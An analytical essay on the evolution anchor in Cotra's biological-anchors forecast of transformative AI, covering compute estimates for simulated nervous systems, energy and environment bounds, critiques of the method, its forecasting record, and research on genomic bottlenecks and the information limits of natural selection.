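The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which realistically reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many compartments adds another three or four orders of magnitude, while models that treat groups of neurons as units can take two or three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer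 would have to be to simulate a billion years of neural activity in one year. Multiplying that speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total in FLOP that we can compare with Cotra's.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstract | 1 | 10^34 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
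| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Most detailed | About 10^10 | 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low, because simulating 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, a billion times faster than real time, takes 10^34 FLOP/s.

The higher figure, 10^34 FLOP/s, fits better with their conclusion that a century of Moore's law wouldn't be enough. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote did 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude, bringing the total to 10^31 FLOP/s. That would just about match the printed minimum but fall a thousand times short of 10^34.

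The two estimates are closer than their headline figures suggest. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would have done about 10^43 FLOP in a billion years, a hundred times Cotra's total. Most of that gap comes from their higher neuron count and the rest from their longer period. The much higher totals in the table depend on how closely a simulation has to copy a neuron. If Cotra is right that 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron is enough, even Shulman and Bostrom's generous neuron count gives no more than about 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

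### Checking the figure against sunlight

Nervous systems run on food, and nearly all food depends on sunlight, so the Sun's energy limits how much computation animals can have done. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2.

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At the Earth's surface temperature of about 300 kelvin, the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate that Erdil based on this limit. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for 10^45 erasures. Erdil reduced this by two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, by four or five because real systems are far less efficient than the limit, and by two or three because most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution.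 He settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Across the full range of his reductions, the total could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

Only the first step relies on a law of physics. The allowances are guesses, so 10^45 is another estimate of evolution's computation rather than a strict limit on it.

In their draft, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow the range by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human being. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than the average joule a person uses. They got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy use of the whole body, and 6 × 10^40 using that of the brain alone. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses are much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

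These bounds are less secure than they look. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, which could power 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency. The bound of 6 × 10^40 therefore depends on further assumptions that lower this figure by a factor of about three million. At the same efficiency, the bound implies that the world's nervous systems used at most about 40 gigawatts on average over the billion years. The brains of the eight billion people alive today use about 160 gigawatts. Humans evolved recently, so this doesn't prove the bound wrong, but 40 gigawatts is little power for all the fish, insects and worms.

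Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP passes the same test. At the brain's efficiency, nervous systems performing 10^25 FLOP/s would need about 200 gigawatts, less than a five-hundredth of the roughly 130,000 gigawatts of sunlight that plants and algae store as food. However, the energy supply would also allow a total a hundred times larger.

An energy limit of this kind applies to what animals did, and a computer that imitates them may need much more energy. For example, predicting the path of a falling leaf takes a great deal of computation, even though the leaf falls without any. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a natural process might use more energy than the process itself. If so, the Sun's energy doesn't limit how much computation a rerun of evolution would need.

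### The cost of a world to live in

The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the computation done by neurons but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Simulated animals would need land, water, weather and other animals in order to evolve. Jennifer Lin, in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, added that they would also need bodies, with senses and limbs to connect their brains to the world.

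Estimates of the extra computation differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude. Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft and current simulations of the atmosphere as possible standards. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere. Both amounts are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP, but one copy of Minecraft couldn't hold 10^21 worms, and a model of the atmosphere doesn't simulate the food they would need.

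At the other extreme, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that a true upper bound requires simulating every molecule. Its estimate starts with 10^10 people made of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is far too low, because atoms interact and the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary, and doubt that every atom in every person mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

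Cotra's report assumes that running a learner takes far more computation than running its environment. This is clearly true of a model that learns from text or pictures, which take little computation to store and supply. She was less sure about learners that need a rich simulated world, but thought it was likely true of them too. Programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she saw no reason for the games' share of the total to grow.

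One commenter on Sempere's objection estimated how detailed an environment could be simulated without adding much to Cotra's estimate. Suppose the simulation uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, in addition to the 10^25 it uses for neurons. This raises the total by 40%, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets about 10^10 FLOP/s. A ten-metre square gets about 10^12, as much as a good graphics card provides, and the commenter thought this was probably enough for detailed physics.

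The budget looks much tighter if we divide it among animals. With 10^21 worms, or two million per square metre, it leaves about 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's share of the world, less than half of what Cotra allows for the worm's nervous system. Giving every worm a modest graphics processor of 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that worms matter much and preferred to give one powerful card to each human-sized creature. That preference is reasonable, but worms account for nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP. If their experience is too unimportant to simulate properly, it's hard to see why their neurons belong in the total.

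Ahuja and Schmidt initially hoped to work out how much computation it would take to simulate the environment. They spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve, and gave up. A smaller planet has fewer habitats and fewer mutations. A coarser simulation may leave out weather, microbes or something else that mattered. Skipping the quiet periods requires knowing which periods were quiet. They also noticed that any answer would defeat the purpose, because Cotra's number is appealing as an estimate of what evolution did, and a simplified world gives only a guess about how little computation evolution could have needed.

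### An estimate, an upper bound and an anchor

The figure of 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of how much computation animals' nervous systems did during evolution, so its accuracy doesn't depend on what engineers go on to do. By the calculations above, it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and by far more if neurons are harder to imitate than Cotra thought.

To treat the estimate as an upper bound on the computation engineers would need, we have to assume that they can search at least as well as natural selection did, that the simulated neurons capture everything important, and that simulating the environment takes little computation. We also have to assume that evolution wasn't lucky, or else add the computation used on planets where it failed to produce human-level intelligence. All of these assumptions are open to doubt, so people who use the number this way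 usually call it a soft upper bound.

An anchor is a quantity that seems relevant to a forecast, which the forecaster uses as a starting point and adjusts up or down for known differences. For her evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that engineers' methods would be about as efficient as natural selection, and left the central figure at 10^41. She thought engineers could do better fairly easily, for example with smaller populations, but she also thought she might have undercounted evolution's computation, and she called leaving the figure unchanged "an easy fudge". She did stretch the distribution towards lower values, so that a requirement far below 10^41 is more likely than one equally far above it.

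If evolution used ten times as much computation as the estimate of 10^41, the estimate is too low and the bound is slightly weaker. Both would still hold if engineers needed only 10^30, but the anchor would then be a poor guide to how much computation they need.

### How Cotra used it

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train a transformative model. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, and gave the evolution anchor only a little weight in that estimate.

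| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
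| More than any of these | No estimate | 10% |

Most of the weight is on the three neural-network estimates. They assume a model that does about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 adjustable parameters. Cotra calculated the training compute as

F × H × K × P^α.

F is the model's FLOP per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. K × P^α is the number of such trials needed, and she took K to be about 1,700 and α about 0.8, based on existing neural networks. A model of this size then needs roughly 6 × 10^14 trials. If each lasts a year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to her median for the longest horizon.

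Cotra considered such long horizons because she thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that natural selection had probably developed this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. So evolution also influenced an estimate that wasn't based on its total computation, and that estimate is only about a thousand times smaller than the evolution anchor.

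The genome estimate instead starts from the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Because the genome is this small, natural selection was searching among fairly short recipes for large brains, not among all the possible ways to connect a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. She doubted that researchers could soon find such a compact design.

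The 10 percent weight on evolution is her probability that the minimum requirement lies around 10^41 FLOP, not her probability that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. She gave 80 percent to the lower estimates, so her probability that about that much would be enough was about 90 percent. She said she could understand someone putting the chance of needing more at 25 percent instead of 10, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50.

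One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP. By her estimate, the world's nervous systems would perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers got no more out of a FLOP than evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with the language model GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution. Both programs are far narrower than an animal, which has to find food and stay alive. Still, it is hard to believe that two seconds of activity in worms' nervous systems could produce anything as capable as GPT-4.

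The second half of the forecast estimated how much compute developers could afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on a single training run would grow to at most 1 percent of the largest country's economic output. The combined forecast gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. If the requirement exceeded all her estimates, she assumed nobody would meet it this century.

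### Whether a bound this high is any use

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, rejected the whole method. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes, he argues that AIs will "consume computations in a very different way from brains", just as chips and cells use energy in very different ways. He points out that nobody would predict the date of human-level AI by asking when a computer will use as much electricity as a brain. He thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it.

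He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, arguing that vast computing power would not have turned the chess programs or chatbots of earlier decades into AlphaGo or GPT-3. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, the blogger Alexander compared Cotra's approach to that of a Victorian who predicts the first spaceship by working out when ships will be as big as the Moon. Ship size is easy to measure and has grown for centuries, but the prediction leaves out the invention of rockets.

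Others replied that computing power and new methods are harder to separate than this suggests. Ahuja and Schmidt cite comments by Carl Shulman and another reader, who argued that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly soon after they get that much compute. If so, a forecast based on computing power already accounts for many of the new methods that will be found.

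Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, replied that her method was for bounding the date of transformative AI, not pinpointing it. A bound requires only that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, even if engineers and evolution work in different ways. Karnofsky thought there was good reason to believe that people can. He accepted that people might reasonably reject evolution's total as a median estimate, but not that it was irrelevant.

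Yudkowsky's objection is strong against anyone who treats 10^41 FLOP as the amount of computation human-level AI will probably need. That amount depends on how engineers' methods work, and we can learn almost nothing about that from worms. The objection is weaker against treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound, because a better method can only reduce the computation required. To overturn the bound, a critic would have to argue that engineers might be worse at searching than evolution, or that rerunning evolution would take much more than 10^41 FLOP.

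Some readers of Karnofsky's reply thought the bound was too high to be useful. Training a recent language model takes about 10^26 FLOP, so 10^41 would cover about a million billion such runs. One commenter asked what practical difference it would make if the figure for evolution were 10^60 instead.

The upper limit matters to anyone who starts with no idea how much computation is needed. Suppose we know only that the requirement is between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, and we treat each of the 15 orders of magnitude in that range as equally likely. The chance that the requirement falls within the first three is then 20 percent. If the upper limit is 10^60 instead, the range covers 34 orders of magnitude and the chance is 9 percent. A defender of Cotra's method argued along these lines and thought this a sensible starting point when there is no better evidence.

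The critic replied that nothing about algorithms makes this even spread likely. The existence of a slow method that works doesn't make it probable that a method ten billion times faster exists, and the speed of evolution has no obvious connection with the speed of training a neural network. This seems right once we know something about neural networks, because their performance at 10^26 FLOP is then much better evidence of their performance at 10^29 FLOP than any estimate of how much computation nematodes did.

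### How the forecast turned out

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Alexander reviewed the whole forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and thinks most of it held up well. AI improved mainly because developers built larger data centres, as she had assumed, and the methods of 2020 kept improving as developers scaled them up. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had replaced them. Cotra was also nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly the price of computation would fall.

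The forecast was late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra expected. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. It compares the predictions with Epoch AI's data on effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how well algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the predicted 1.3 times. Over six years, the predicted growth in effective compute multiplies it by about 2,000, and the actual growth multiplies it by about 1.5 million.

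Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied largely on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that nobody has achieved. Later research found that algorithmic progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 network had become an easy task. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

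By comparison, the choice of anchors made little difference to the central date. Alexander found that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the human-brain estimate with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. The evolution anchor mostly affected the probability of very late dates. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who thought evolutionary algorithms were inefficient, wanted to reduce its weight to 3 percent.

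Faster algorithmic progress lowers the evolution anchor too, because Cotra stated all her requirements in terms of 2020 methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for six years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 700, from 10^41 FLOP to roughly 10^38. This assumes that improvements in training language models would make a search like evolution's more efficient by the same factor, which nobody has shown.

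Alexander's article gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the 10^41 in Cotra's report. He describes it as the number of calculations in all animal brains throughout evolutionary history, which is the same quantity Cotra estimated. Erdil's calculation from sunlight also gives 10^45, but Cotra's forecast didn't use it. The discrepancy between Alexander's and Cotra's figures doesn't affect Alexander's explanation of why the forecast was late.

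The forecast's record tests Cotra's assumptions about growth better than it tests her anchors. Alexander argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, which in his view rules out the estimate with the shortest horizon. But he was writing before anyone had built AGI, so nobody yet knew how much computation it takes. If somebody trains a human-level system with 10^30 FLOP, the evolution anchor will still be a correct upper bound, though a very loose one. The only direct way to refute it would be to use 10^41 FLOP and still fail to produce a human-level system.

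## What evolution found: a learning algorithm or finished knowledge

The design of the human brain fits inside a fertilised egg, however much computation evolution used to find it. An engineer who hopes to use far less needs to know what that design contains. It might be mainly a learning algorithm, a compact set of rules by which a brain improves with experience. If so, someone who wrote an equally good algorithm directly would need computation for little besides training. But the design might also contain a lot of knowledge about how to see, keep one's balance and recognise a face, which an artificial learner would have to get from somewhere else.

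### How much a genome can hold

The human genome's 750 megabytes are the most that its 3 billion base pairs can hold. Each pair can take four forms, which takes two bits to record, for a total of 6 billion bits. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared a genome's capacity with the wiring of a brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses. Picking out one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

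10^14 synapses × 37 bits per synapse = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even before recording how strong each connection is.

A nematode's genome is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. It holds about 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons has only about 91,000 entries. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A large brain has too many connections for the genome to list, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, so the genome has to supply rules for growing them instead. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify a grid of any size.

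The bottleneck means nobody can inherit an adult's memories, but 750 megabytes leaves plenty of room for innate knowledge. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He argues that natural selection would favour innate behaviour because an animal that performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and takes a month to learn the rest, if both end up equally good. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change too quickly for the genome to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

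Some of what animals inherit prepares them to learn. Rats have brain cells that map their surroundings, and these cells start forming a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The pup inherits the ability to make maps and learns what goes in each one. Zador suggests that the bottleneck favors general abilities like this, because a small genome has to reuse the same rules for many purposes. For example, the parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing have quite similar wiring.

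A genome's size is a poor guide to how much useful information it contains. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, but we have no reason to think it has 40 times as much built-in knowledge. Size is an even worse guide to how hard the information was to find, just as a mathematical proof that fits on one page may have taken a century to discover.

### Squeezing a skill into a small genome

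Zador and three colleagues later tested how much skill a small genome can carry (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used one neural network as the brain and a much smaller one as the genome. The brain network did a task such as reading handwritten digits. The genome network took the labels of any two neurons in the brain network and gave the strength of their connection.

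The team trained the brain network for a while, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. They built a new brain network from the genome network's output and repeated the process, 500 times for the digits. They then measured how well a newly built brain network performed before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary full training |
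|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on either task. When the team shuffled the digit network's inherited weights, its initial performance fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their values. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost perfectly from the start after being compressed roughly 3,500-fold, to fewer than a thousand numbers. A simulated cheetah could run well from its first attempt, though the team reported this at only 4.9-fold compression.

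These tiny genomes contained nearly finished skills rather than a general method of learning, so the human genome's small size doesn't show that evolution mainly found a learning algorithm.

The inherited networks started at a higher level but didn't learn any faster from there. Inheritance helped with some new tasks but not others. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits. But a genome trained on the photographs was as useful for reading house numbers as the full set of weights, although it was 92 times smaller. When the new network inherited only its first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for directly copied weights. Early layers tend to detect simple features that many kinds of picture share.

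These compression ratios are still far below the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest workable genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which would allow much greater compression in larger networks, but they didn't test networks near the size of a brain. They also trained both networks by gradient descent and fed what each brain learned straight back into its genome, which animals can't do. The experiments therefore show what a small genome can contain, but not how much searching natural selection would have to do to find such a genome.

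### How fast selection adds information

The rate at which selection can add information to the genome gives another estimate of how much evolution put there. Suppose each pair of parents has four offspring and two survive to breed. Selection has kept half the offspring, which adds at most one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. With N offspring per pair, the limit by this reasoning is log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Even 16 offspring would allow only three bits for the brain, the immune system and everything else combined.

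The biologist Motoo Kimura took a similar approach in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He found that genetic information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a species loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. At what he considered a standard rate, he calculated that higher animals had gained about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. That is 12.5 megabytes, a sixtieth of the human genome's capacity.

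Dividing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by Kimura's 10^8 bits gives 10^33 FLOP of evolutionary computation per bit, as much as a billion human brains perform while growing up. The comparison is rough, because Cotra counted every animal and Kimura counted the information gained along one line of descent. But it shows how a small design can take an enormous amount of computation to find.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different limit in 1999. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes and criticises his model. Each genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With sexual reproduction, it can gain up to about the square root of G bits per generation.

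The square root comes from the spread among random genomes. Their number of good bits averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G bits. Without sex, the survivors' descendants are nearly copies of them, and the variation soon runs out. Sex shuffles the survivors' genes into new combinations, so the next generation again contains individuals well above the average.

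For a genome of G = 10^8 bits, the standard deviation is 5,000, and the first round of selection adds about 4,000 good bits. The gains shrink as the bad bits run out. If p is the fraction of good bits, then each generation raises it by about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/G).

Going from p = ½ to p = 1 at this rate takes about 2√G generations, which is 20,000 here. At one bit per generation, gaining the same 10^8 bits would take 100 million generations.

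This calculation assumes that every bit contributes separately and equally to fitness, that the population is large and starts with both versions of every bit, and that sex mixes the genes completely. It also leaves out harmful mutations and assumes that the fitter half always survives.

Worden thinks the model is irrelevant to real species because it assumes separate contributions to fitness. The parts of an eye or a brain have to work together, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. In such cases fitness is more like a product than a sum, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. He therefore defends the limit of log₂(N/2) bits, and expects the brain's share to be less than one bit per generation. The human line has had perhaps 100,000 generations in the last 2 million years, so at that rate the expansion of our brains would have added less than 100,000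 bits of design, or about 12 kilobytes. MacKay's maximum rate of 10^4 bits per generation would allow 10,000 times as much.

But the lower limit doesn't follow from rejecting MacKay's model. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general limit that doesn't require genes to contribute separately. The information gained in a generation is at most

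k × N × C.

Here N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Very strong selection on one gene may gain only one bit per unit of C, which is why the older calculations gave such strict limits. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of C. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues applied weak selection to 1,000 genes in a population of 40. Each gene carried about 0.088 bits, for a total of about 88 bits.

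Mutation also limits how much information a genome can keep, because it constantly damages what selection has built. Yudkowsky argued for a tight limit in the blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, but later added that a simulation with sexual reproduction had not matched it. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a genome could sustain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues cite a formula with the same inverse-square relationship, which applies when selection is weak and mutations are common. If this relationship held generally, the whole human genome could be meaningful.

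So the limits on selection don't prove that evolution stored only a few megabytes. Worden's point about parts that must work together is still a reason to expect much slower progress than in MacKay's model. His conclusion that human brains needed little new design also has some independent support from Zador, who sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle absent from a mouse's.

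### Whether people will write the learner

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to engineers' code and argues that people will write the learning algorithm for human-level AI themselves. His argument depends on the claim that automated search is the best way to design a program that takes little enough compute to run millions of times in trials and is too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises objects meets both conditions, because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as all the shapes and colours of trucks.

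Learning algorithms are the opposite. A single trial may take weeks on a supercomputer, but the principles are simple. One is that something you have seen before will probably turn up again. Byrnes adds that if a search did produce a learning algorithm that nobody could understand, it would probably run many orders of magnitude more slowly than one that programmers understood and could optimise.

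He also appeals to precedent. The people who built flapping machines, and those now working on artificial photosynthesis, studied the natural versions and experimented, without rerunning evolution. When he wrote, humans had invented all the well-known learning algorithms, including the complicated one behind AlphaStar, and automated methods had at most adjusted some of the settings.

On this view, engineers can leave out much of what evolution built into us. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system, based mainly in the neocortex, and other systems that supply rewards, reflexes and bodily control. Engineers could write something like the learning system and choose their own rewards. A computer doesn't need heart-rate regulation or an instinctive fear of spiders.

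Byrnes argues that evolution could have taken a long time to produce a technological civilisation even if the crucial learning algorithm is simple, because the algorithm also needs a large enough brain, suitable rewards and a culture full of ideas. Early humans had little reason to share ideas without listeners, or to listen when nobody was sharing any, whereas programmers can give a machine an existing culture.

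Byrnes's critics reply that search may design the learner, as evolution did. GPT-3 can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Nobody programmed that ability; gradient descent produced it while training the model to predict text. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in a sense but doubts that this kind of learning is enough. People working on a hard problem keep learning and build on what they learn, while GPT-3's weights stay fixed as it answers. Researchers have since used computers to discover new learning algorithms, which weakens his argument from precedent.

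Even if the critics are right, engineers may not need as much computation as evolution did. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples came out of one training run, so the same computation covered both the search and the training. Byrnes's argument affects the amount of computation most if nobody can write a good learner and the only alternative is to train an immense number of candidates, each for something like a lifetime.

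### Lessons lost at death

That is roughly what evolution did, according to the AI researcher Quintin Pope in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. The next generation has to learn the same things again, starting from genes that selection has changed only slightly. If a brain makes just two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update to the genes.

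Human culture partly solved this problem, because people can teach their children some of what they have learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survives this way, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This assumes that one update in a brain is worth as much as one generation of selection.

Pope was arguing against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. He thinks the human jump happened because culture removed an enormous source of waste that AI development never had. Developers put much of their computing into a single large model and use small ones to plan it, rather than training a model for billions of steps, deleting it and then making one small change to the design. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models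 trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

He doubted that the experiments used to tune GPT-4 took as much compute as its final training. Denain and Wu later found that final training runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing, which suggests that developers use more compute on experiments than he thought, although the figure covers much besides tuning. Still, a factor of ten is tiny compared with a factor of a billion.

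Some of evolution's repetition was useful. Natural selection can test a learner only by letting it learn, and much of what an animal learns, such as where to find this year's fruit, would be no use to its descendants. Learning can also change the genome indirectly. If learning a behaviour quickly helps animals survive, selection can gradually make it innate, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. So we can't simply divide evolution's computation by a billion to find out how much the same design would need without the repetition.

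### What one upbringing costs

Engineers who had a learning algorithm as good as a child's could skip evolution's search, but they would still have to train a model with it. Under the lifetime anchor, this training would take 10^24 FLOP, the amount of computation one human brain performs from birth to adulthood.

That total depends on Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. One of his methods starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method uses the Landauer limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which is one reason to doubt that matching the brain takes much more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

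Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over an upbringing of 32 years. Stopping at 20 years would reduce the total by only a little over a third, which is small compared with the 10,000-fold width of that range.

Cotra's median for an estimate based on one lifetime was 10^28 FLOP, which she thought was far too low. Epoch AI's summary gives two of her reasons. The first is that machines are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts. The second is that if so little compute were enough, a system trained with as much as AlphaStar, about 10^23 FLOP, would have had a substantial chance of transforming the world, but AlphaStar only played StarCraft.

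Innate structure is a further reason. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches. If we counted only the computation after birth, the colt's walking would appear to need a few hours of training and the spider's hunting none. Nobody could build a hunting robot with so little computation. The spider needs no training because its nervous system already contains the skill when it hatches. Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated cheetah shows the same thing on a small scale. With random initial weights, it needed thousands of attempts to learn to move forward, but with inherited weights it ran at the first attempt. Counting only its training after "birth" would omit all the training that produced its genome.

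Human babies are less capable than colts, but they can tell faces apart soon after birth. Zador compares a child's experience with that of a system trained on more than 10^7 labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, to receive that many examples in a year. He argues that children manage with far fewer partly because evolution had already prepared their brains for what they would encounter.

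Evolution is much less likely to have prepared us specifically for algebra or reading, which are too recent. Moravec, whom Zador quotes, thought that human perception and movement drew on a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and not especially difficult in itself. If so, a machine might need much less inherited knowledge to do mathematics than to walk across a crowded room. The definition of human-level intelligence used here covers cognitive abilities, so engineers may not have to replace everything a child inherits.

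The amount to add to 10^24 FLOP therefore depends on how much computation it takes to supply the rest in some other way. Engineers could design some of the structure by hand, as they did with image-recognition networks that treat every part of a picture alike, or use an automated search to find it. They could also train the machine on a vast amount of human writing, so that it learns some of what a child would have inherited.

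## Why a directed search can cost less than natural selection

Natural selection used trial and error to find the structure that a child inherits. Engineers who need a substitute for that structure will have to search too, but they can decide what to test, how to score it and when to give up. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies in how natural selection produces intelligence, which they think a programmer running an artificial version could avoid fairly easily.

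### Where natural selection wastes effort

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants. Extra intelligence often doesn't, because a bigger brain needs more food and more time to grow. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to be useful, so a gene that improves learning spreads slowly. This delays any later improvement that depends on it. By contrast, a programmer can score candidates on intelligence alone, with tests that get harder in small steps.

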